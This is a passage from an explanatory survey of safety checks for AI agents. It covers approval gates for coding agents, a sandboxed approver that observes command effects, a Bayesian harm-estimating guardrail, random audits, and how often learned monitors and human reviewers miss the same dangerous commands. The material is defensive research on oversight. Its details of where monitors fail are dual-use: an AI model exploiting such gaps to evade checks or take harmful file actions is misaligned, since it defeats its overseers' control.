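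A long list of gated actions can defeat its purpose if people have to approve each one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe, because every routine question leaves people less attention for the dangerous ones.

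Automated gates don't tire, and they work better when their rules are specific. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 23 models on artificial agent actions covered by 28 rules. Every model caught more violations when the rules included examples and counterexamples. With these additions, Jev 1.14 caught 98.2% of violations, up from 89.3%, and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. It took about 0.12 seconds per decision. Beno works at Agent Approve, and real actions may be harder to classify than artificial ones.

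The text of a command may not reveal what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for rebuilding a program, which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a file in the project defines what "clean" means. The paper's system, Caper, saves a snapshot, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changes, and gives a summary to a language model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

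Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks with a hidden danger and 102 harmless counterparts with the same request and command. They used the same approving model throughout and varied its input.

| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
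| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Using predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than using observed ones, but the model could tell the twins apart only with observed effects. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and costs rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task on a second benchmark of 682 tasks. There, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. The auto mode here used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the 14.8% doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

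Caper resembles a planner with an almost perfect world model because it tries an action before committing to it. This works for files but not for effects outside the container, such as a message already sent. It also wouldn't work for a robot, which can't undo a real crossing.

### An independent estimate of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm separately from the system that chose the action. It considers many theories of how the world works and weights each one by how plausible it is given the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The majority may outvote that member, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee is at least as high as the correct one. Since some theories are more plausible than others,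 the guardrail selects the theory that maximises

P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

and uses that theory's estimate of harm.

Suppose the first theory is that forklift drivers always brake in time. It has a weight of 0.9999, and under it the chance of harm from crossing without stopping is 0.001%. The second theory, that drivers can't see the robot, has a weight of 0.0001, and under it the chance is 50%. The weighted average is about 0.006%, below the lane's limit of 0.01%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the crossing. The cautious guardrail instead multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm and selects the theory with the larger product. The products are about 0.001% and 0.005%, so it selects the second theory, estimates the chance of harm at 50% and blocks the crossing. If the weights are accurate, the average is the right figure for the cost-based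 rule. The cautious version protects the robot while the true theory still has little weight, but it will also block many safe actions.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough independent data, the selected theory's estimate of harm is at least as high as the true probability. This result requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, and the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. They prove a separate bound for non-independent data. Someone must also supply information about what counts as harm, and computing the weights for a realistic set of theories could take enormous effort. The support for this approach therefore comes mainly from theorems, not from error rates in working systems.

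*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building such a guardrail around other AI systems as a second layer of protection. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail that withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount compared with doing nothing. Raising the chance of harm from 0.01% to 0.1%, for example, raises the log-odds by about 2.3. According to the paper, abstaining can also be risky. For example, a robot that freezes halfway across the forklift lane is in more danger than one that keeps going.

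### Random checks of confident actions

Engineers can also check a random share of the actions that the policy is confident about. If they check a share r of all actions and n violations occur, the chance that every violation escapes is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are checked, there is a 37% chance that the checks miss all of 100 violations, and about a 5% chance that they miss all of 300. A robot that breaks the rule on each of its 50 daily crossings reaches 300 violations in six days. In the earlier example, checking 1% of the 9,800 familiar decisions, or about 98, would have a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 49 violations.

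Random selection doesn't depend on any model of where the danger is, so it can find faults that nobody expected. It also gives engineers a fair sample for estimating the violation rate or training a safety critic. But the checks directly prevent only about 1% of violations, even when run before the action. Most of the benefit comes from finding and repairing faults, so random checks suit frequent violations better than a single catastrophic one, which they miss 99% of the time.

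The result also depends on how reliably reviewers recognise violations. If they recognised only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance that all 300 violations go undetected would rise from 5% to about 66%. Very low violation rates also take a long time to confirm. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes 30,000 clean checks, which would require three million decisions at a check rate of 1%. Engineers could check crossings more often than empty aisles, but they would then need to know where the stakes are high.

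### Can the check be confidently wrong too?

A learned estimate of harm can be as confidently wrong as the policy, and so can a further model that checks the estimate. This regress is a serious objection to safety critics, learned filters and classifiers. The usual reply is that a check needs only to make different mistakes from the policy, which is more likely if it learned from different data with a different objective. The share of actions that end in an unprevented violation is

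P(policy violates) × P(check misses | policy violates)

The warehouse policy breaks a guardrail in 0.5% of familiar situations. It can meet the 0.01% limit only if the check misses at most 2% of those violations. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to testers, and SEVI missed 18% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions. At miss rates like these, one learned check would not be enough. Two checks with those miss rates would together miss just under 2%, but only if their errors were independent.

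Anthropic's study allows a rough test of whether people and the classifier make independent errors. People rejected 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If the errors were independent, the two percentages would be about the same. So people and a language model, which learn in very different ways, tended to miss the same commands. Most of the testers approved almost everything, though, and careful reviewers might overlap less with the classifier.

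In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that a language-model agent consult a set of written rules before every consequential action. This covers actions the model is confident about, but the same model both chooses the action and judges it. Even another company's model may share many of its errors, as Kaddour and colleagues found, and there is even less reason to expect different errors from using the same model twice.

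The best evidence for the reply comes from giving the check different information. Caper's approver made far fewer mistakes of both kinds when it received the observed effects of a command, although the model was the same. SEVI and UNISafe provide narrower evidence. Both reduced failures by acting on the check's own uncertainty, which helps in unfamiliar situations but not when the check is confidently wrong. None of these experiments measured how often a policy and its safety check were confidently wrong about the same action, which would do most to settle the question.

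A hand-written rule, such as one that calls for planning at crossings marked on a map, can end the regress because it isn't learned from the policy's data. Such a rule usually fails by omission, as when someone paints a new crossing and forgets to add it to the map. Random checks are a good way to find these gaps.

### Which triggers address which causes

The table compares the triggers on the three causes of a confident violation. It assumes that the planner or reviewer each trigger calls applies the guardrail correctly.

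| Trigger | Residual risk: the confidence is justified but too low for the stakes | Mistaken belief: the policy wrongly treats the action as safe | No weight: the policy's objective ignores the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty trigger | Only if its threshold reflects the harm and its score tracks the risk | Only if the networks disagree | No |
| Safety critic | Yes, if its threshold reflects the harm | Yes, where its examples of violations cover the case | Yes, if someone labelled these violations |
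| Hand-written filter | Yes, within the limits of its model | Yes, if its sensors and model are right | Yes, for rules that someone wrote into it |
| UNISafe | Partly, since it doesn't allow for ordinary randomness | Yes, if it recognises the failure or its prediction is uncertain | Yes, for labelled failures |
| Gate by type of action | Yes, for listed actions | Yes, for listed actions, if the reviewer has better information | Yes, for listed actions |
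| Harm-probability guardrail | Yes, if its limit reflects the harm | Yes, if the true theory has enough weight | Yes, if its definition of harm includes the guardrail |
| Random checks at 1% | Rarely in time | Usually only after many violations | Usually only after many violations, if the checker knows the rule |
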